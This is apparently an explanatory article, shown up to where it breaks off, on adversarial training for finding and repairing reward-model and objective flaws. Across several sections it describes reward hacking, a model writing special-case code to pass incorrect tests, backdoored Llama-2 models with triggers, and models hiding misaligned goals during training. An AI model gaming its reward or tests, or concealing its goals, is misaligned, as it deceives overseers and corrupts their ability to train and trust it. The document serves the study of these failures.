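# Adversarial training for finding and repairing flaws in AI training objectives

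## Training objectives, reward models and adversarial examples

In adversarial training, developers make a machine-learning model more reliable by searching for inputs on which it fails and then training it on them. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in the 2010s and have since applied it to the training objectives of AI systems, the scores that determine which behaviour training reinforces. These scores can have errors that do not appear in ordinary data, so an adversary, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, searches for them. Developers then correct the score and repeat the search. Most of the published work concerns language models, because their scores usually come from other trained models, which have their own weaknesses.

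### Losses, rewards and what they stand in for

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve a measured quantity. In much of machine learning, training lowers a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. In reinforcement learning, training instead raises a reward, which measures how good an action or answer was. Researchers call the model that acts or answers the policy.

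Both quantities are substitutes for what designers want. A company building a chat assistant wants true and useful answers, but it has no formula for truth or usefulness, and it cannot pay people to read every answer the assistant writes during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the current substitutes by where the score comes from: a reward model trained on human preferences, a judge (a language model that grades answers), or a program such as a unit test or a mathematics checker. All three lose information. A reward model reduces many people's views about tone, accuracy and safety to one number, and a judge has the blind spots of its underlying model. A checker is exact but narrow. If it checks only the final result, a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores as high as a sound derivation.

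The substitute is a proxy reward. The trusted score or human judgement against which researchers check it is the gold reward.

A proxy often tracks the intended goal when designers choose it, then stops tracking it once a system is trained to maximize it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot. The robot normally uses more bleach the more it cleans, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring the bottle down the drain. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI, raising the proxy reward by means that do not serve the intended goal is called reward hacking.

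*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this pattern formally. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving, produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When reinforcement learning maximises speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes get worse.

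Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that when every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy meets this condition only if it rescales the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every useful proxy can therefore be hacked, and the practical question is whether developers will find the flaw before a model learns to exploit it in training.

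### Outer and inner alignment

A bad objective is one of two broad reasons a trained model may do the wrong thing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the terms outer and inner alignment to distinguish them. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what its designers want, and inner alignment is the match between the goal a trained model pursues and the objective it was trained on. Strictly, the paper defines the inner alignment problem only for models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal.

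In their example, a model earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward during training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the model may head for the red objects. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the reward was right but the model learned something else. The bleach robot is a failure of outer alignment, because its reward is wrong even if the robot pursues it perfectly.

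A reward model is itself trained, so its mistakes may come from limited data or poor learning. For the policy it scores, however, they are mistakes in the objective, so they count as failures of outer alignment.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the now-standard method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields a set of preference pairs, each made up of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(prompt, answer).

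A formula for paired comparisons, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns two such scores into a probability. The chance that a person prefers the first answer is σ(lead), where the lead is the first score minus the second and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training minimises

loss = −log σ( r(prompt, preferred answer) − r(prompt, rejected answer) )

averaged over the pairs. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the formula gives it a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. At a tie the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer trails by 1, its probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Only differences matter: adding 10 to every score would change nothing. And the loss directly constrains only the scores of answers that are in the data. For everything else, developers rely on the model to generalise.

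A reward model generalises well on ordinary answers. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of unseen labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so this kind of accuracy test can show little further improvement.

Researchers can expose errors in reward models by deliberately constructing pairs of answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one surface feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Across the five features, reward models and judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon, reward models and people disagreed more than half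 the time, yet the training data favored jargon only slightly. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Averaged over the features, more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human approval (−0.12) and clearly positively with reward model approval (+0.36).

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise

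average r(prompt, answer) − β × (drift from the starting model)

Here the answers come from the policy itself. The drift is a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues show theoretically that maximising a proxy reward minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty must be stronger when the two rewards are more weakly correlated. They argue for a different measure of drift, one that compares the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they take. But a penalty only keeps the policy away from regions where the reward is wrong, and doesn't correct the errors there.

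Developers can also update the reward model by collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers and training it again. The InstructGPT team described this option, though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The new comparisons cover answers the policy happens to write, while an adversary searches for answers it has not yet written.

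### Adversarial examples in image classification

The idea of training on deliberately hostile inputs comes from computer vision. An adversarial example, in the original sense, is a picture with a small, calculated change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a cheap way to make them. They compute how the loss responds to each pixel and shift every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

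attacked image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

Their explanation is that small changes add up across a picture's hundreds or thousands of pixels. Changes that hardly matter in any single pixel can change the output a lot when they all push it in the same direction.

On handwritten digits, a network that misclassified about 1% of normal images misclassified 89.4% of attacked ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow's team then trained a network on an equal mixture of the normal loss and the loss on attacked images, recomputing the attacks as the network changed. Its error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same size, and these still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked images, depending on the type of noise. The large improvement therefore depended on training with images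 found by searching for the network's weak points.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the procedure as a single formula:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters and L the loss. The change δ must come from S, a set of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, a search for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. If training drives the value close to zero, no attack in S works, including those nobody has thought of.

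That guarantee holds only for changes inside S, and only if the attacker has found the maximum. Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum by taking many small gradient steps and moving the image back into S after each one. Under their strongest attacks, networks trained this way correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits, but only 46% of images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

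Adversarial training is harder to apply to reward models than to image classifiers for two reasons. First, the correct label for an attack sample may not be known. A perturbed picture of a 3 is still a picture of a 3, but a reward model scores an answer to a prompt. Attackers usually take the prompt as given and search for an answer that scores high but deserves to score low, though they can also vary the prompt or perturb a model's internal state. An answer found this way may look like nothing in the training data, in which case somebody has to judge it. Second, text has no obvious counterpart to S, the set of allowed perturbations, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

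### From the 2016 proposal to a repeated search

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed adversarial search for rewards in a list of preliminary ideas against reward hacking. They observed that the system in training is in effect already an adversary of its reward function, because it benefits from any error it can find while the reward function stays fixed. They suggested turning the reward function into an agent that looks for scenarios that the system rates as high-reward and a human labels as low-reward. This checking agent must be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. They ran no experiment. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues later automated such a search in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), where they remark that relying on human annotators, as the 2016 proposal suggests, would be expensive and difficult.

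Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an agent can only exploit a flawed reward model with inputs it can produce through its own behaviour in its environment. This restricts a robot, because a pattern of pixels that fools the reward model may not correspond to any scene the robot could bring about. The restriction is much weaker for a chat assistant, because the text it writes is what the reward model takes as input, and little besides the drift penalty discourages strange text.

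Leike and colleagues also separate reward gaming, in which the reward gives a high score to bad behaviour, from reward tampering, in which the agent bypasses or alters the reward itself. Better reward models can in principle fix reward gaming, but the researchers consider whether this is possible in practice "arguably one of the biggest open questions" about the approach.

The method that grew out of these ideas runs in a loop.

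1. Search: an adversary looks for answers that the current reward scores too high, or for pairs that it ranks the wrong way round.
2. Check: a person, or some other trusted source, decides whether each find is a real error.
3. Repair: developers use the confirmed errors to change the reward.
4. Renewed search: the adversary attacks the repaired reward, because the old attack samples show only whether the old errors have gone.

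The high-scoring answers an adversary finds need careful checking, because some will simply be good, and training the reward model to mark those down would damage it. The check also has to come from outside the training loop. Wang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other with no external reference, they can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Developers usually have no better signal for when to stop than a search that finds nothing, which shows only that this adversary found no flaws with this budget.

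### What a repair can change

The most common response to a confirmed error is to change the training data and keep the same loss formula. Developers add the attack answer to the preference data as the rejected half of a pair and train again with the Bradley-Terry loss. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something close to this with their artificial pairs, labelling the answer with the exaggerated feature as rejected. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained. The average gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, held up.

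Sometimes it makes more sense to change the reward formula by adding a term or a gate. Wang and colleagues describe models that had to draw boxes around objects in pictures. Some learned to raise their hit rate by drawing boxes that covered the whole image. One remedy subtracts a penalty for the size of the box. A gate is blunter, and one visual reasoning system uses it to skip the training update when the model has misperceived the image, however good its final answer is. Neither remedy depends on a reward model learning correctly from examples, but someone has to know what to penalise or require.

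Other errors come from the specification, the written account of what the system should do. If the instructions for labellers contradict themselves or leave a case open, even labels that follow them perfectly will reproduce the flaw. Search can expose these flaws too. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios, each of which forced a choice between values. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent. The scenarios also revealed principles that conflict and passages too vague to separate a good response from a poor one. More labels would not settle such cases. People first have to decide what they want, and may then also need new labels or a new reward formula.

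### A worked example

Two features are enough to show why attack samples help and how they can do harm. Suppose an answer has a quality and a surface cue, such as length or jargon, and the reward model computes

reward = a × quality + b × cue

The designers care only about quality, so b should be zero. Training has so far produced a = b = 1.

In the ordinary preference data, better answers also have more of the cue. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1 higher on both features in every pair. Its reward is then higher by a + b = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit these pairs equally well, so the reward function the designers want (a = 2, b = 0) has the same loss as one that rewards only padding (a = 0, b = 2), no matter how many such pairs the data contains.

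Now an adversary finds an answer that is worse than an honest one by 1 in quality and higher by 2 in the cue. The honest answer's lead is 1 × a − 2 × b = −1, so it trails. A person checks the pair and marks the honest answer as preferred, and the developers take one gradient step of size 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the step changes each weight by

0.5 × (1 − σ(lead)) × (preferred answer's advantage on that feature)

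With a lead of −1, the middle factor is 0.73. The weight a rises by 0.37 to 1.37, and b falls by 0.73 to 0.27. The honest answer now leads by 0.83.

The step slightly weakens the reward model's performance on ordinary pairs, where the preferred answer's lead shrinks from 2 to 1.63 and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.18. Anyone who looked only at this loss would conclude that the reward model had got worse. Real reward models can behave the same way. In one experiment in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), strong adversarial training left a reward model with a higher loss on ordinary held-out data than the untreated model had, but a language-model judge rated the policies trained against it higher than those trained against the untreated model.

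The repair is also incomplete, because b is still above zero. An answer that is worse by 1 in quality used to need a cue advantage of more than 1 to win, and now it needs a little over 5. An adversary that can add only 2 units of the cue will miss the remaining flaw, but one that can add 6 will find it, and training on its samples will push b down further in the next round.

The weights start again at a = b = 1, but this time the checker makes a mistake. The adversary submits an answer that is better than its rival by 1 in quality and equal in the cue, and the checker marks it as rejected. The answer marked as preferred trails by 1, so the push is as strong as before but in the wrong direction. The weight a falls to 0.63 and b stays at 1. The honest answer in the earlier attack pair now trails by 1.37 instead of 1.

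| Reward model | a | b | Preferred answer's lead, ordinary pair | Honest answer's lead, attack pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| After the correctly labelled attack pair | 1.37 | 0.27 | 1.63 | 0.83 |
| After the mislabelled pair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.63 | −1.37 |

On ordinary pairs, the repaired and damaged rewards both score the preferred answer 1.63 higher than the other. To tell the two rewards apart, a tester needs a pair in which the better answer has less of the cue.

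## Telling a flawed objective from a badly trained model

When an adversary gets a bad answer out of a model, the reward may be wrong, the policy may have learned the wrong behaviour from a correct reward, or the model may be too weak to answer well. A new objective would not help in the last case. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributed many of the failures in its own adversarial training project to lapses in capability.

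### Comparing a failing answer with an acceptable one

Developers can tell a flawed objective from a badly trained model by comparing two answers to the same prompt, the failing one and an acceptable one. People judge which is better, and the developers score both with the reward they used in training. If the reward gives the failing answer the higher score, the objective is at fault. If it ranks the answers as people do, the developers check whether the model can produce the acceptable answer at all.

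The test follows the classification of a policy's behaviour in a new environment in Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). Competent but undesirable behaviour is a failure of outer alignment if the original reward scores it highly, and of inner alignment if the reward scores it low. Incompetent behaviour is a capability failure. But one bad answer does not prove incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally calls a model capable of a task if a new prompt or a little fine-tuning gets it to do the task well quickly compared with learning the task from scratch.

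| Answer the reward scores higher | Can the policy produce the acceptable answer? | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failing one | Either | Flawed objective | Correct the labels, reward model or formula, then retrain the policy |
| The acceptable one | Yes | Gaps in training, poor generalisation or a wrong goal | Keep the reward and train on more varied situations |
| The acceptable one | No | Missing capability | Teach the skill, or start from a stronger model |

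The wrong repair can do damage. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned model of its environment and a learned reward model. Improving the environment model would normally make the policy more reliable, but if the reward model is biased, it only makes the policy better at planning towards the wrong goal.

### The boat race and the goblins

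A well-known example of a flawed objective comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI trained an agent to play in 2016. Most people would try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

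The game's score ranks the lagoon loop above a finished race, even though people would prefer the finished race. The agent was plainly competent, so more training on the same score could only have made it better at circling. The remedies OpenAI discussed all change where the training signal comes from, by copying human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a reward from many similar games. OpenAI also warned that if a neural network computed the inferred reward, adversarial examples could give it "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

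A decade later the company ran much the same test on a commercial product, after its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to one reward, which was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Investigators compared the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with those of outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

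But the reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it did not. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, which reusing model outputs as training data can reinforce. The case therefore combined a flawed reward with unwanted generalisation, so OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to the model's prompt in the coding tool Codex.

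### When the ranking of two answers misleads

A reward can score the acceptable answer higher than the failing one and still make the failure more common, because training compares the failing answer with everything else the policy produces. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CriticHack* with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of three. When they fine-tuned its policy on Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and openings of the wrong drawer rose by 10.9.

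The reward model looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts, where a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. The figure was only 54%, barely better than chance, when successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures alone. The overall figure was higher mainly because most other failures made little progress and scored low.

The drift penalty described earlier explains the rise. With this penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each outcome's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Roughly, an outcome becomes more frequent if it scores above the outcomes it can replace.

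For example, suppose a robot succeeds 20% of the time with a reward of 0.8, opens the wrong drawer 10% of the time with a reward of 0.7, and fails in other ways 70% of the time with a reward of 0.1. With β = 0.5, the best policy succeeds 44% of the time and opens the wrong drawer 18% of the time, although success has the highest reward. If opening the wrong drawer earned 0.1 instead, the best policy would do it 6% of the time.

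Developers therefore need to compare the failing answer with the policy's usual answers as well as with a good one. A better test is to change only the reward. Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Successes rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Since only the reward differed, the original reward caused the extra failures.

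The opposite mistake is to blame a reward error that had no effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified class of policies, that wrong scores on answers the policy almost never produces barely change the result of training. An adversary may therefore find a real reward error that did not cause the failure under investigation. The error can still matter later, because the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues and another policy may produce such answers more often.

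### Sound rewards and bad lessons

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a partner that took the correct route. When researchers replaced that partner with one that took a wrong route, the agent followed it too and received repeated penalties. The agent still navigated well, and the correct route still earned more reward than the wrong one. But the agent had learned to follow its partner, which in training had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order.

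The usual repair is more varied training. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and behaved properly. Language models can fail for similar reasons. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that do well in reinforcement learning but fail on tasks the training did not cover.

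*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports a failure that more coverage would not have prevented. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test each, and a system prompt that urged it to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the incorrect ones. The model wrote such code 28% of the time. The researchers then trained it on only the honest solutions, with the system prompt removed. After training, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

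Although every solution was honest, the model mentioned the tests in half of the accompanying reasoning traces and stated an intention to pass them in about a third. Training apparently reinforced that reasoning along with the honest code. The effect depended on how the model behaved before training. GPT-4.1, which had cheated often, cheated less after the same training.

Whether the objective is at fault here depends on what the reward covers. A reward that covered only the final code would have scored every sample correctly, while one that also covered the reasoning could have marked some of them down. Ngo accepts that as developers learn to reward more of what happens inside a model, more failures will count as errors in the reward, and he thinks this makes them easier to fix.

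The test is also inconclusive when nobody knows how the training reward would have scored the two answers. InstructGPT, for example, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions, so the model learned to be informative regardless of harm. But the labellers were told to put helpfulness first and might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the objective was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labels on such questions were noisy, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

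For unclear cases, Ngo suggests asking how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. If a few easily corrected examples had a large effect, the reward caused the failure. If even large changes would hardly have helped, the cause is how the model generalises. This question is better than asking how the reward would score the new situation, because scores the model never received cannot have shaped it. But it is much harder to answer, because it requires tracing a failure back to particular training examples.

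### Four reasons for attacking a policy

An informal taxonomy from an online alignment forum lists four reasons for adversarial training. All four concern faults in the trained model, and they require different attack samples.

- The model relies on a mistaken heuristic, such as recognising objects by fine-grained noise in the picture. Any example that separates the heuristic from the intended task is useful, even if the error in it is trivial.
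- The model has a misaligned goal and behaves well in training because this serves the goal. The adversary tries to make it believe that it has a chance to misbehave safely. Such a failure exposes a plan the model already had, so the adversary only needs to detect it, and the damage in the example is unimportant.
- Someone else can manipulate the model, for instance another AI system whose messages turn it against its users. Here the adversary should look for the most harmful failures.
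- The model is incompetent in some situations, like a self-driving car that does not recognise an oncoming vehicle. Again the most harmful failures matter most.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly distinguishes malign failures, which come from bad aims, from benign ones, which come from incompetence. The preference for jargon described earlier is a mistaken heuristic in this sense, but it is found in reward models, so retraining them changes the objective of every policy later trained on them.

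Suppose a model has to recognise injuries and does not count a gunshot wound as one. If it does not know that bullets injure people, it lacks a capability. If it knows that its designers would count the wound and ignores this, it is misaligned. The taxonomy leaves open a third case, in which the model understands gunshot wounds but has learned that "injury" means wounds from swords and knives, because nearly all the training examples were of that kind.

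The taxonomy's suggested criterion is whether the problem would shrink as the model becomes more capable. This tentatively puts the case with the capability failures, because a more capable model would be better at guessing what people want and at asking when unsure. The repair depends less on this classification than on whether the training reward made the same mistake. If the reward scored gunshot wounds correctly, the policy needs more examples of them. Otherwise, developers need to correct the reward first, or the new examples will teach the same narrow meaning.

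### ReGap: inferring the reward from the model

Anyone without access to the training reward cannot run the test directly, and companies often disclose little about how they trained a model. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, work backwards from the trained model instead. If the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β), then the change in an answer's probability reveals its reward, up to a constant factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. They call this the implicit reward:

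implicit reward = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability for the model before this training. Their measure, ReGap, is the implicit reward of a harmless answer y minus that of a harmful answer y′:

ReGap(x, y, y′) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − log( π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) )

The term that depends only on the prompt cancels out. If training made the harmless answer four times as likely and the harmful one half as likely, ReGap is log 4 − log 0.5, or about 2.1. A value near or below zero means training favoured the harmless answer little or not at all, and the researchers read this as a sign of a misspecified reward.

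They tried ReGap on five versions of the language model Llama-2-7B in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each version had its own trigger, a string of text that produces harmful answers when added to a prompt. ReGap was positive on about 80% of prompts without a trigger, about 60% with another version's trigger, and almost none with the version's own trigger.

The measure therefore responds strongly to a planted flaw, but the set-up made the flaw easy to detect. The researchers knew each trigger and used it to generate the harmful answers, so those answers were bound to be likely when the trigger was present. On ordinary prompts, the measure also failed to favour the harmless answer about one time in five.

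### What an implicit reward cannot show

ReGap does not distinguish bad scores caused by the reward from those caused by the training. As Xie and colleagues note, any fine-tuned model has an implicit reward, including one that learned by copying examples without a reward. The formula assumes that the model is the best possible policy for its reward. A real model may have been trained badly, in which case its implicit reward would be wrong even if the objective was right.

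Real training can fall far short of that best policy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested four openly available chat models on pairs of answers that people had ranked. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40% to 54% of pairs. Perfect training on the same preferences would have scored 19 to 59 percentage points higher. These figures are not ReGap scores, because they compare raw probabilities rather than changes from a starting model.

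Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary and implicit reward models more directly in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. In each pair, the preferred answer agreed with a statement and the rejected one disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. The implicit rewards depended on particular words, so ReGap could report a misspecified reward merely because an answer was worded differently. The weakness is specific to wording, and on new subjects such as mathematics or code the implicit rewards did about as well as the ordinary ones or better.

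A model can also have a good implicit reward and be unable to act on it. Razin and colleagues also trained a model on routes through a network of points, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model could not produce any correct routes. Comparing two ready-made answers would not have revealed that it lacked this capability.

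Reconstructed rewards can be fairly accurate when training has gone well. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward by comparing a model's answers before and after training, and in its experiments the result had a correlation of 0.89 with the known reward. But an outsider who does not know the real reward cannot tell whether a particular model was trained well enough for the reconstruction to be accurate. Developers who still have the reward can find out by scoring the same two answers with it.

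## Retraining reward models on the answers that fool them

Correcting a reward model with attack samples takes many pairs of answers that the model misjudges. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 found and labelled such pairs automatically. They search for errors in different ways, and each relies on an assumption about which answer is better instead of a human label.

### An adversary trained against two reward models

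Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech developed Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an adversary. The adversary learns to write answers that a target reward model scores too high. Excellent answers also score high, so the target's score alone can't identify the overrated ones. The method therefore adds a second reward model and looks for answers on which the two disagree.

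The idea comes from work on ensembles, which are groups of models that differ in their training data or in the random choices made during training. These models usually give similar scores to inputs that resemble their training data. Their scores spread out on unfamiliar inputs because the training data does not determine what those scores should be. A wide spread therefore suggests that an answer is out-of-distribution. With only two models, the spread is proportional to the difference between their scores.

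Rewarding the adversary for a large difference has a drawback, because both models may rate an answer as good and differ only on how good it is. Bukharin and colleagues therefore rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and give the adversary this reward:

target's score − λ × second model's score, if the target's score is above T

target's score − C, otherwise

T is the average score that the target gives to answers to the same prompt from the model that the adversary started as. The weight λ, which the team set to 8, 10 or 12, makes a low score from the second model count for far more than a high score from the target. C is a constant large enough that answers scoring below T earn the lowest rewards. Among those answers, the reward still rises with the target's score, which leads the adversary up towards T.

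An invented example with λ = 10, T = 0 and C = 25 shows which answers this reward favours.

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and both models score it high | 2 | 1.5 | −13 |
| Bad, and both models score it low | −2 | −3 | −27 |
| Bad, but the target scores it high | 1 | −3 | 31 |
| Bad, but both models score it high | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| Good, but the second model scores it low | 1 | −3 | 31 |

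The adversary gets the most reward for answers that only the target scores high. Without the threshold, it would get 28 for a bad answer that both models score low, almost as much as for a real attack. In an experiment with small reward models, removing the threshold cut the attack's success rate from 93% to zero, and giving the two models equal weight cut it to 16%. The example also shows two weaknesses. The adversary gets as much reward when the second model is wrong as when the target is wrong, and it gets very little for a bad answer that both models overrate.

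Other researchers had subtracted disagreement from the reward as a penalty while training a policy. Bukharin and colleagues found a reason to use it to search for answers that fool the reward model instead. On ordinary answers, their disagreement measure had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05), so a penalty would mostly add noise to the training. On the adversary's answers, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is strong.

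### From attack answers to a new reward model

Training the adversary produces many answers, and a filter keeps only the clearest attacks. To pass, an answer must receive a score above T from the target, and its disagreement must have a z-score above 1.96, meaning that it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. If disagreement followed a bell curve, about one ordinary answer in 40 would pass the disagreement test. In the small-model experiment, the attack's success rate was 73% without the filter and 93% with it.

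The team then pairs each attack answer with an ordinary answer to the same prompt. The ordinary answer is labelled as preferred and the attack answer as rejected, and nobody checks these labels. To avoid preferring a poor answer, the team chooses an ordinary answer that the target scores above the average for that prompt. The target still scores the attack answer higher, so it ranks every new pair the wrong way round.

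The team added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch on the combined set. A new adversary then attacked this model, and the team added the examples it found to the data for the next reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and the team stopped.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2026) extends adversarial training to models that check a solution step by step. As the model solving the problems improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes becomes worse at catching them.

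### Attacks on three large reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four annotators compared attack answers with ordinary ones in 50 pairs for each method, without knowing which method had produced an answer. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attack answer and the annotators preferred the ordinary one. Two language models also judged the pairs.

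| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | High scores for text without punctuation |

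Any reader would notice these flaws. They had survived because preference data rarely includes answers that have no punctuation or break into gibberish halfway through, so training had never penalised either flaw.

Ordinary policy training is much worse at finding such errors. The team trained a policy on each reward model for three times the duration that gave the best results, which should encourage reward hacking. People judged only 18% to 24% of the resulting answers to be successful attacks. In a separate experiment with small reward models, many of the answers from such overlong training were still good and only had quirks such as too much formatting. Replacing words with synonyms, an older way of attacking text classifiers, succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases against the large models.

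People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70B model, but Llama 405B, acting as an automated judge, confirmed only 24%. A developer who used this judge to check the attacks would have discarded most of the real errors. Some of the gap may reflect inconsistent verdicts, because the judge had to prefer the ordinary answer in both orders of presentation to confirm an attack. But Bukharin and colleagues suspect that attack answers can fool judges too.

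Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and attacks involving the Skywork model transferred only weakly. This is partly because the 70B model served as the second model in the attacks on the other two. Those adversaries therefore earned reward for answers that the 70B model scored low.

### Policies trained on the repaired reward

The team tested retraining on reward models with 8 billion parameters that it had trained itself, not on the three large models. It used the smaller models to train policies of the same size. In one set-up, the 70B reward model supplied all the preference labels and served as the gold reward. The other used human preference data.

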